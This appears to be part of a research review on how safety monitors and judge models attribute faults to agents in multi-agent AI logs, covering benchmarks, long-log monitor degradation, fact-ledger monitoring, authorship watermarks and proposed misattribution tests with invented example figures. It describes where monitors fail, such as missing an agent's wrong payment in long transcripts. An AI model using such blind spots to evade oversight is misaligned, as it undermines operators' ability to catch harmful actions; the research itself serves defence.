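Aegis is the most relevant of the three to misattribution because its judges name agents. Its usual measure, *F1*, combines the share of named agents who were faulty with the share of faulty agents who were named. On 600 conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. The gap is much larger when the whole list of names has to be right, which GPT-4.1 managed in 20.7% of conversations and the rule in 1.5%. F1 is a poor measure for a monitor because a rule that never clears an innocent agent scores almost as well as GPT-4.1.

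The audit also found 417 cases in which the name on an Aegis label matched no agent in the conversation. In 275 of these, the name differed from an agent's only in capitalization or spacing. Ignoring such differences raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 50.0% to 67.3%. A test that treated every mismatch as a wrong agent would have counted many correct attributions as errors.

Xu and Gao did not audit the original Who&When. Its agents made their own mistakes, so it has no inserted text to recognise, but a judge might still use other cues, such as one agent being at fault unusually often. Xia and colleagues' judge also learned from the evaluators' answers rather than directly from the labels, which makes such shortcuts less likely. Even so, a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a fine-tuned judge can link actions to agents in other logs.

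### Monitors on long logs

Failure attribution starts from a run known to have failed, but a safety monitor usually has to decide first whether anything is wrong. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors do this as logs grow, and one of its tasks involves linking a role to a person.

In the logs, an agent reads a user's emails and files and then pays people what the user owes them. In the role task, the user asks the agent to pay the Logistics Lead, whom a file identifies as Jake. The agent pays Jake in the good version of the log and Olivia in the bad version. A monitor that attaches the role to the wrong person could approve the payment to Olivia or flag the payment to Jake. The other three tasks concern a payee's exact address, a series of related payments and a limit on what the agent may pay for.

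The researchers extended the logs with unrelated emails and file searches to more than 50,000 tokens. A monitor gave each log a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and they measured the *suspicion gap*,

Δ = average score for bad logs − average score for good logs.

A gap near zero means the monitor can't tell the two apart, whether it trusts or suspects every log. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank towards zero as logs got longer, most sharply for the address and related-payments tasks. On the role task, the gap was small at every length. Other researchers have also found that monitors miss more harmful actions in longer transcripts.

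The gap on the role task was low even in short logs, so length can't be the main reason for the low gap. The monitor may have failed to connect the role with Jake. It could also have detected that the agent paid Olivia instead of Jake and classed this as an innocent mistake, because its instructions were to look for harmful uses of information and not to treat actions as suspicious just because they lacked explicit authorisation. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to ask the monitor who the Logistics Lead was.

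#### Extracting the facts first

Yang and colleagues then split the work into two stages. One model reads the whole log and extracts a *ledger*, a short, neutral list of the relevant facts. Another model reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. For the role task, the ledger records the role, who holds it according to the log, and whom the agent paid.

In logs of more than 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised Sonnet 4.5's gap from around zero to more than 1.5 on most of the tasks. It helped all seven Claude models that the researchers tested with the payment limit, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder tasks. On the related-payments task, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid why the pattern mattered, so the scoring model scored it too low.

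The comparison overstates the benefit of separating facts from judgment. The ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious, while the ledger model had instructions written for the one violation that might be present. On the role task, the ledger model also had to end with "pass" or "fail", and the scoring guide assigns 1 to a pass and at least 4 to a fail, so a correct ledger almost automatically produces a large gap in scores. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same specific question about the same log.

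The design is still promising for catching misattribution because someone can check whether a ledger entry linking a role, a person and a payment matches the log. A suspicion score of 4, by contrast, doesn't show what the monitor believed. But as with any summary, a wrong name in the ledger would carry through to the score.

All of these logs are synthetic and record a single agent, so the monitor never had to identify which agent misbehaved. In Who&When and Aegis, the judge has to choose among several agents, but it is told from the start that something went wrong. A monitor of a multi-agent system has to both detect a problem and identify the agent responsible, and good results on each task separately don't guarantee good results on the two together.

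### Better records and narrower questions

#### Recording what each agent received

Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer can't reliably identify the cause because the logs contain only the agents' outputs. If the Coder opens the October file and the log omits the instructions it received, a judge can't tell whether the Coder chose the wrong month or followed a bad instruction.

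To measure the effect, they removed information from TraceElephant's logs.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No descriptions of the task, agents or system | 57% | 23% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The judge that reads the whole log at once also did better with logs that included the agents' inputs, even though these logs were longer. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent rose from 51% to 62%. This is good evidence for recording inputs, because the failures and labels were the same in each comparison. The judge probably improved mostly at identifying causes, since the reduced logs still showed what each agent did.

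#### Checking one possible error at a time

*VerifyMAS* starts from the error instead of the agent. The judge receives a list of possible errors, each written as a statement such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and decides whether the log supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The judge has to name an agent only for errors that the log supports. The table shows the F1 scores for naming faulty agents.

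| Model | Aegis, alone | Aegis, with VerifyMAS | Who&When, alone | Who&When, with VerifyMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 50.3 | 55.6 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.8 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 36.0 |

The method improved every model on Aegis but made three of these four worse on Who&When. The gains on Aegis are doubtful, because they bring most of the models to about 49.2%, the score Xu and Gao obtained by blaming every agent. A judge that checks a long list of errors may score higher simply because it names more agents. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4.1 alone scored 50.0% in Xu and Gao's test and 37.5% here.

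The method helped more with identifying what went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for the type of error rose from 19.9 to 27.3 on Aegis and from 11.1 to 12.9 on Who&When. But its score for pairing each error with the right agent was below 8 on both benchmarks, with or without the method. A judge that finds the right errors and the right agents but matches them wrongly, which would be misattribution, scores zero on pairs. It also scores zero if it gets either the errors or the agents wrong, so we can't tell from the low scores how often misattribution happened.

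#### Signals that identify the author

Sometimes the log has lost the agents' names, for example because someone copied the text into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting the author's identity into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose each token. A reader wouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds the keys can compute a score for each agent a over a window of w tokens starting at token t:

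f(t, a) = (1/w) Σⱼ xⱼ(a),

where xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits that agent's key. The auditor looks for points where the leading agent changes, divides the text there, and assigns each segment to the agent whose signal is strongest.

With four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right one. GPT-5-mini, which was given only the text and the number of agents, assigned about 31% correctly with four agents and 20% with six, barely better than chance. It also had to find where one agent's text ended and the next began, so the comparison exaggerates how badly it recognises authors. Still, a monitor that loses the agents' names is unlikely to recover them reliably from writing style.

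Nian and colleagues also damaged the short Who&When logs and had a judge find the responsible agent from the whole log.

| Log | Right agent, no signals | Right agent, with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Message boundaries shuffled or merged | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Names removed | 4.2% | 24.5% |

The judge could hardly name anyone once the names were removed, so the fall to 4.2% reflects missing information rather than confusion between agents. The signals recovered a little under half of the original accuracy. They didn't improve accuracy on intact logs, so an operator who controls the log gains more from keeping its names and message boundaries than from the signals.

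The method also needs every agent to use its key, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. Nian and colleagues did not test it against agents that try to remove or forge the signal. Even an intact signal identifies only who wrote a passage, which may report another agent's action.

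## A direct test of misattribution by monitors

To measure how often a monitor names the wrong agent, researchers would have to plant similar actions among several agents, so that the action itself doesn't reveal who took it. They would then sort the wrong answers by type. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Some existing work comes close to this test. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests models on material from everyday life and lists attributing statements to the wrong person as one of four recurring sources of error. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes software that damages a correct agent log and checks whether a judge prefers the original. It can replace a tool's name with another from the same log or insert a call to an invented tool. These two changes correspond to misattribution and fabrication, applied to tools instead of agents, but KC reports results only for ordinary text.

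*AgentTrace* (2026) offers synthetic logs of three to five agents, with an exact record of which step caused each failure. Its agents have separate jobs, such as Planner, Coder and Executor, so a model could often use the job titles to work out who took an action. Kwon and colleagues' same-person questions test the right kind of link, but in human conversations.

Two tests could fill the gap. In one, the monitor names the agent that took an action, and in the other, it judges whether a statement about an agent is true. Both tests are proposals, and their results below are invented to show the arithmetic.

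### Naming the agent

Each log has 120 lines, 15 from each of eight agents with neutral names such as Ash and Birch. In one log, Birch emails a version number to a vendor called Halden. Four other agents email other things to other vendors, and three send no email. The monitor must answer "Which agent sent the version number to Halden?"

The researchers write 1,000 such logs. They rotate the names and the order of speaking, so that each name appears equally often as the sender, as an agent with a similar action, and as an agent without one. A monitor that favours the name "Ash", or whichever agent speaks first, gains nothing overall. All eight agents speak equally often, so always naming the busiest one doesn't help either.

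Suppose the monitor gives these answers:

| Agent named | Answers | Expected from even guessing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor | 900 | 4 | 896 |
| One of the four with a similar action | 88 | 16 | 72 |
| One of the three without | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The three agents without a similar action sent no email that the monitor could confuse with Birch's, so the 12 answers naming them count as guesses, or four per agent. If guesses were spread evenly over all eight agents, there were 32 in total, including 16 that named the four agents with a similar action. The other 72 answers naming those four are misattributions, a rate of 7.2%. With 1,000 independent logs, the 95% interval is about 5.2% to 9.2%.

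In general, if m agents did something similar and c agents did not, the estimate is

M = L − (m/c)C,

where L is the number of wrong answers that name one of the m agents and C is the number that name one of the c agents.

Sorting answers this way can reveal patterns that accuracy alone does not. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly without help, and added a true passage that did not apply to the question. On average, models chose the wrong option that the passage suggested 29.3% of the time and any other wrong option only 1.7% of the time. The passage had clearly misled them, since models that were guessing would have chosen the other wrong options far more often.

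#### When guesses are uneven

The 7.2% figure depends on the assumption that guesses spread evenly, and several results suggest they don't. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), models had to say which priority a partner had been assigned. When the context didn't state the partner's priority, most answers gave that of Robin, a bystander who appeared in the text.

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had auditor models read reports filed by a chain of agents and say where a fault began. In 95% of cases, the auditor named a source that one of the agents had proposed. When no agent had proposed the true source, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Picking at random would have found it 20% of the time, and always accusing the same position in the chain would have found it up to 31% of the time. Given the raw documents from the same cases, the auditor found it 60.3% of the time. The auditor's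 errors therefore followed the accusations in the reports. Logs for the naming test should contain no accusations, or the test will partly measure how readily a monitor repeats them.

Rotating the names removes a preference for a particular name or position, but not a preference for agents that did something similar. A monitor might remember only that the sender was one of the five agents that emailed vendors, and guess among them. That would be a guess from partial memory, like that of listeners who remember only that a woman spoke. The monitor would never guess the three agents without an email, so the calculation would count every wrong guess as a misattribution.

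Let w be how many times more often a guess names each of the four agents than each of the three. The estimate becomes

M = 88 − 16w.

To find w, the researchers could replace the actor's email with an unrelated action, ask the same question and require the monitor to name someone. No answer would be correct, so the answers would show whom the monitor names when it guesses. The table leaves out answers that name the actor whose email was replaced.

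| Guesses that name one of the four | w | Misattributions per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 80 |
| 57% (even guessing) | 1 | 72 |
| 73% | 2 | 56 |
| 80% | 3 | 40 |
| 88% | 5.5 | 0 |

Guesses seem likely to favour the four, which would make the even-guessing estimate too high. If 88% of guesses went to the four, they would divide between the two groups exactly as the monitor's wrong answers did, and the test would provide no evidence of misattribution. If guesses instead avoid the four, the estimate is too low.

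This correction may subtract too much. In a log without the actor's email, a monitor could mistake another agent's email for the one in the question. The correction would subtract that error too, although it is a confusion between similar actions and not a guess. Reporting both figures, for example 7.2% with even guessing and 4.0% with w = 3, would give a reasonable range.

The researchers should also run these logs with "none of them" as a permitted answer. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that model judges always named someone when asked about robot accidents that were nobody's fault. A monitor that can't decline to name anyone will falsely accuse agents even if it never confuses one with another.

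### Judging statements

The other test uses conjunction foils. The monitor reads a log and judges a statement such as "The Coder opened the October payroll file and emailed the vendor." The researchers make three versions of the log and keep the statement the same.

| Version of the log | Who opened the file | Who emailed the vendor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Coder | Coder | True |
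| Foil | Coder | Reviewer | False |
| Absent part | Coder | Nobody | False |

The test gets its three answers by changing the log rather than the statement, because some statements might sound more plausible than others. In the version with an absent part, the Reviewer takes another action of similar length, which keeps the logs about equally long.

Suppose the monitor accepts the statement in 9% of the foil versions and in 2% of the versions where nobody emailed the vendor. The 2% estimates how often it says "true" carelessly or invents an email. The excess is 7 percentage points. With 1,000 independent items of each type, the 95% margin of error is

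1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/1000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1000) ≈ 0.020,

so the interval runs from about 5 to 9 points.

The subtraction follows the same logic as comparing conjunction errors with feature errors in human vision. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) used a similar comparison for lists of words. The researchers asked four models whether a list had included certain absent words, some related to the listed words and some unrelated. With only their recurrent memory, the models wrongly said yes to between 45% and 99% of the related words. Three of them said yes to at most 10% of the unrelated words, so the relation between the words caused most of their errors. The fourth exceeded 10%, so part of its error rate reflected a general tendency to say yes.

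The test includes true versions of the statements to catch a monitor that rejects every statement. Without them, such a monitor could look as good as an accurate one. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 logs from a simulated support desk, 300 of which contained a planted fault. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty logs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

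Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty log with the clean log it came from. Another judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty logs. It couldn't have detected these faults, because its input was the same for the faulty and clean logs. It flagged the clean logs just as often, so the paired difference was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, the difference for these faults rose to 1, the maximum.

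#### What the excess includes

A monitor can accept a foil without attributing the email to the Coder. It might check that someone opened the file and that someone emailed the vendor, without checking that the same agent did both. The excess would include these answers, because a monitor that checks this way would reject the statement if nobody had sent an email.

A follow-up question helps to separate misattribution from an incomplete check. After the monitor accepts the foil, the researchers ask it who emailed the vendor, in a new conversation so that it doesn't defend its earlier answer. If it answers "the Coder", it has misattributed the email. If it answers "the Reviewer", it probably could have linked the email to the right agent but didn't do so when it accepted the foil. Both errors lead to a false accusation, but a more explicit instruction might fix only the incomplete check.

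#### What 7% would mean in use

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain a real violation. In each of the other 9,990, two agents have done things that would break a rule only if one agent had done both, like opening the payroll file and emailing an outsider. If the excess of 7 points carries over to these transcripts, misattribution and incomplete checks add

9,990 × 0.07 ≈ 700

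false alarms. The 2% of careless or invented answers add about 200 more. Even if the monitor catches all 10 violations, only about one flag in 90 is real.

The number of extra false alarms depends on the number of opportunities as well as the rate. If only one clean transcript in ten contained two such actions, there would be about 70 extra false alarms. If every clean transcript contained five independent opportunities, about 30% would produce at least one false alarm, adding roughly 3,000. Operators could estimate the number of opportunities by counting how often different agents in their own logs take actions that would break a rule in combination.

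The test also needs a large set of clean logs because violations are rare. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean logs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. If 5% of logs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags would have been correct. At the company's much lower rate of violations, a 3.6% false-alarm rate would produce 360 false alarms for every 10 real cases. Even if a judge raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean logs, its true rate could still be high enough to produce about 37 for every 10 real cases.

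### What to vary

Researchers could then change one feature of the standard log at a time to find out what causes the errors.

| Feature | Versions to compare | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 6, 8 or 12 agents, with 20, 15 or 10 lines each | 120 lines and four similar actions |
| Names | Birch and Cedar, or Coder 1 and Coder 2 | Actions and order |
| Order of turns | Interleaved, or each agent's turns together | The wording of every line |
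| Actions | Interchangeable, or a different kind for each agent | Number of agents and lines |
| Second task | Name the sender only, or also score every agent for risk | The log and the length of the prompt |
| Labels | A name on every line of one log, or a separate record for each agent | The events |

Transcript length needs to stay fixed as agents are added, because longer transcripts can also cause errors. *Classifier context rot* found that current monitors missed more dangerous actions in longer transcripts. Keeping the length fixed does leave each agent with fewer lines. The number of similar actions should also stay at four, or a rise in errors could come from the extra opportunities for confusion rather than the extra agents. A further condition could raise the number of similar actions while keeping the number of agents constant.

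#### Names and actions

The comparison between interchangeable and distinct actions is probably the most informative, because *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models make more binding errors when objects share features. When actions are distinct, no other agent has a similar action, so misattributions to such agents can't be counted separately, and the comparison has to use the overall error rate or the foil test.

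Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, found that shared structure did more harm than similar names. They gave models 300 records, totalling about 20,000 tokens in every condition, and asked for a value from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was always right when the other records were unrelated filler. Its accuracy fell to 88.9% when the other records followed the same template but described other entities. It was always right when those entities shared a surname with the right one. GPT-4.1 scored 96.7% and 98.3% in those last two conditions, a difference too small to interpret.

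This result may not hold for agents. Two people who share a surname still have different first names, which may have been enough to tell them apart, while "Coder 1" and "Coder 2" differ by a single character. The names condition should therefore include both partly similar names, such as "Birch Coder" and "Cedar Coder", and names that differ only by a number.

In a separate experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in a long passage along with decoys, which were sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 100% with 100 surrounding sentences and 80% with 300, 500 or 1,000. They found that every wrong answer was a decoy value from the passage. This is the pattern the naming test is meant to detect, but there were only 10 trials at each length and so only six errors.

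#### Order, second tasks and labels

Grouping each agent's turns together changes how far apart lines are as well as how the agents' turns are interleaved, so the researchers should ask equally often about lines near the beginning, middle and end. They should also keep each line's time or step number, or the grouped version will contain less information about when things happened.

The second task follows the method of Gupta and colleagues, but it needs its own control because adding a task also lengthens the prompt and the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) controlled for length in an experiment where models had to count while doing another task, by replacing that task with material of the same length that required little work. With these controls, models could count 90% to 103% as far as they could with no added material. One of the real tasks reduced this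 limit further in each model. For a monitor, the control could be an equally long set of instructions that requires no judgment about other agents.

A separate record for each agent may reduce errors because it puts the agent's name and actions together and lets the operator show the monitor one agent at a time. To separate these effects, one version of the test should give the monitor all eight records at once, and another should give it a single record per question. If only the single records reduce errors, the name labels were probably adequate and the errors came from showing the monitor other agents' actions.

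Testing every combination in the table would take 96 conditions. Changing one feature at a time would take eight, including the standard log, but could miss a feature that does harm only in combination with another. Interchangeable actions and interleaved turns are the pair most worth combining, because a monitor that loses only one of the two cues they remove could rely on the other. With 1,000 items of each type per condition, a difference between two foil excesses would be clear only if it were at least about 3 points. Strong monitors may also make too few errors to compare. In *Slot Machines* (2026), many large open models failed when a single word had to be linked to two entities, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Testing such monitors would require harder logs, with the difficulty set in advance on separate examples.

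### Separating misbinding from other causes

Both tests can show that a monitor pairs a real action with the wrong agent. To find out why, the researchers also need to know which line the monitor used. They could ask the monitor for the line number after it names an agent.

| Cause | Typical wrong answer | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | Cites Birch's email to Halden but says Cedar sent it | Showing one agent's lines at a time |
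| Poor search | Cites Cedar's email to another vendor and correctly says Cedar sent that one | Pointing the monitor to the right part of the log |
| Guessing | Names agents in the same proportions as when the email is missing | Allowing "can't tell" |
| Ambiguous log | Names an agent that careful human readers also name | Rewriting the line |

The clearest sign of misbinding is an answer that cites the right line but names the wrong agent. When actions are interchangeable, these errors should become more common, and the monitor should accept more foils without a similar increase for statements that include something absent from the transcript. If the monitor usually cites another agent's email, it has selected the wrong entry, as Donk proposed for the coloured letters. This is still misattribution, because the report credits Birch's action to Cedar, but better search might fix it.

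Scoring only the named agent doesn't capture this distinction. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because agents act more than once. Ghaffari and colleagues had models cite the record they used and scored the citation separately from the answer.

Having to cite a line may itself prevent errors, so on half of the logs the monitor should only have to name the agent. If errors are much rarer when the monitor has to cite a line first, operators have an easy way to reduce them, but the error rate measured with citations would underestimate the rate for monitors that don't cite lines.

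For written reports, someone has to determine where each wrong answer came from. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of long spoken conversations, uses a model for this, without showing it the list of error types. The model records only whether the answer came from the right session, another session or nowhere in the conversation, and fixed rules then assign the error type. The same method would work for agents, but the model could misattribute actions too, so a person should check a sample of its results.

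#### Ambiguity and giveaway cues

Ambiguous logs could account for the whole result. If 7% of the foil logs could reasonably be read as making the statement true, a monitor that never confused who did what could still produce the 7-point excess. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a benchmark that traces an agent's action back to the earlier line it was based on, at least one reviewer flagged 246 of the 1,396 items (17.6%). Two people should answer every item without seeing the key, and the researchers should remove any item on which either person disagrees with the key. The researchers should also put lines in which one agent reports another's action in a separate condition, given how Rodrigues's judge scored such reports.

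Planted actions can also stand out by their wording. In another experiment, limited to agent tasks, Xu and Gao found that reading a turn's words helped a classifier find planted errors but not mistakes that agents had made unprompted. The naming test can avoid this problem if the researchers write all five emails in the same way and only then choose at random which one to ask about, so that nothing in the log marks the target. As a check, a model given the question and the list of names, but no log, should be right one time in eight.

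The margins of error given above hold only if the items are independent. Fifty of Mohammadi's faults added an invented promise to the agent's reply, but they used only four different promises. The step-checking judge caught one promise all 8 times it appeared and the other three only once in 42 appearances, so the result depended more on the four promises than on the 50 logs. Asking several questions about each log also makes the items dependent. If researchers ask five questions about each of 200 logs, and answers about the same log have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the foil test's margin grows from 2.0 to about 2.6 points. Xu and Gao account for this dependence by resampling whole groups of logs from the same task.

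#### Looking inside the monitor

With an open model, researchers can also check whether the right link was still available in the monitor's activations when it answered wrongly. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) did this with lists of eight entities, each paired with a task. It tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them made enough mistakes to analyse. In the median model, a probe of the activations recovered the right task for 29% of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for picking at random from the eight tasks.

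To check that the probe was reading the link, they kept the list the same and changed only the entity in the question. The probe's answer tended to change accordingly, which wouldn't have happened if it had only detected which tasks were present or which came last. Shifting the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models, but it also made some correct answers wrong.

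If a similar probe failed on a monitor's wrong answer, the monitor might still have stored the link in a form the probe can't read.

Which agent the monitor wrongly names is another clue to whether misbinding caused the error. When Tang and colleagues altered a model's activations at the name of an object, about 80% of the resulting errors named an object one place away from the right one. If a monitor mostly blamed agents introduced just before or after the actor, that would be consistent with the same kind of positional error. Errors spread evenly over the four agents would not rule out misbinding, because models have shown no preference for neighbours when their activations were not altered.
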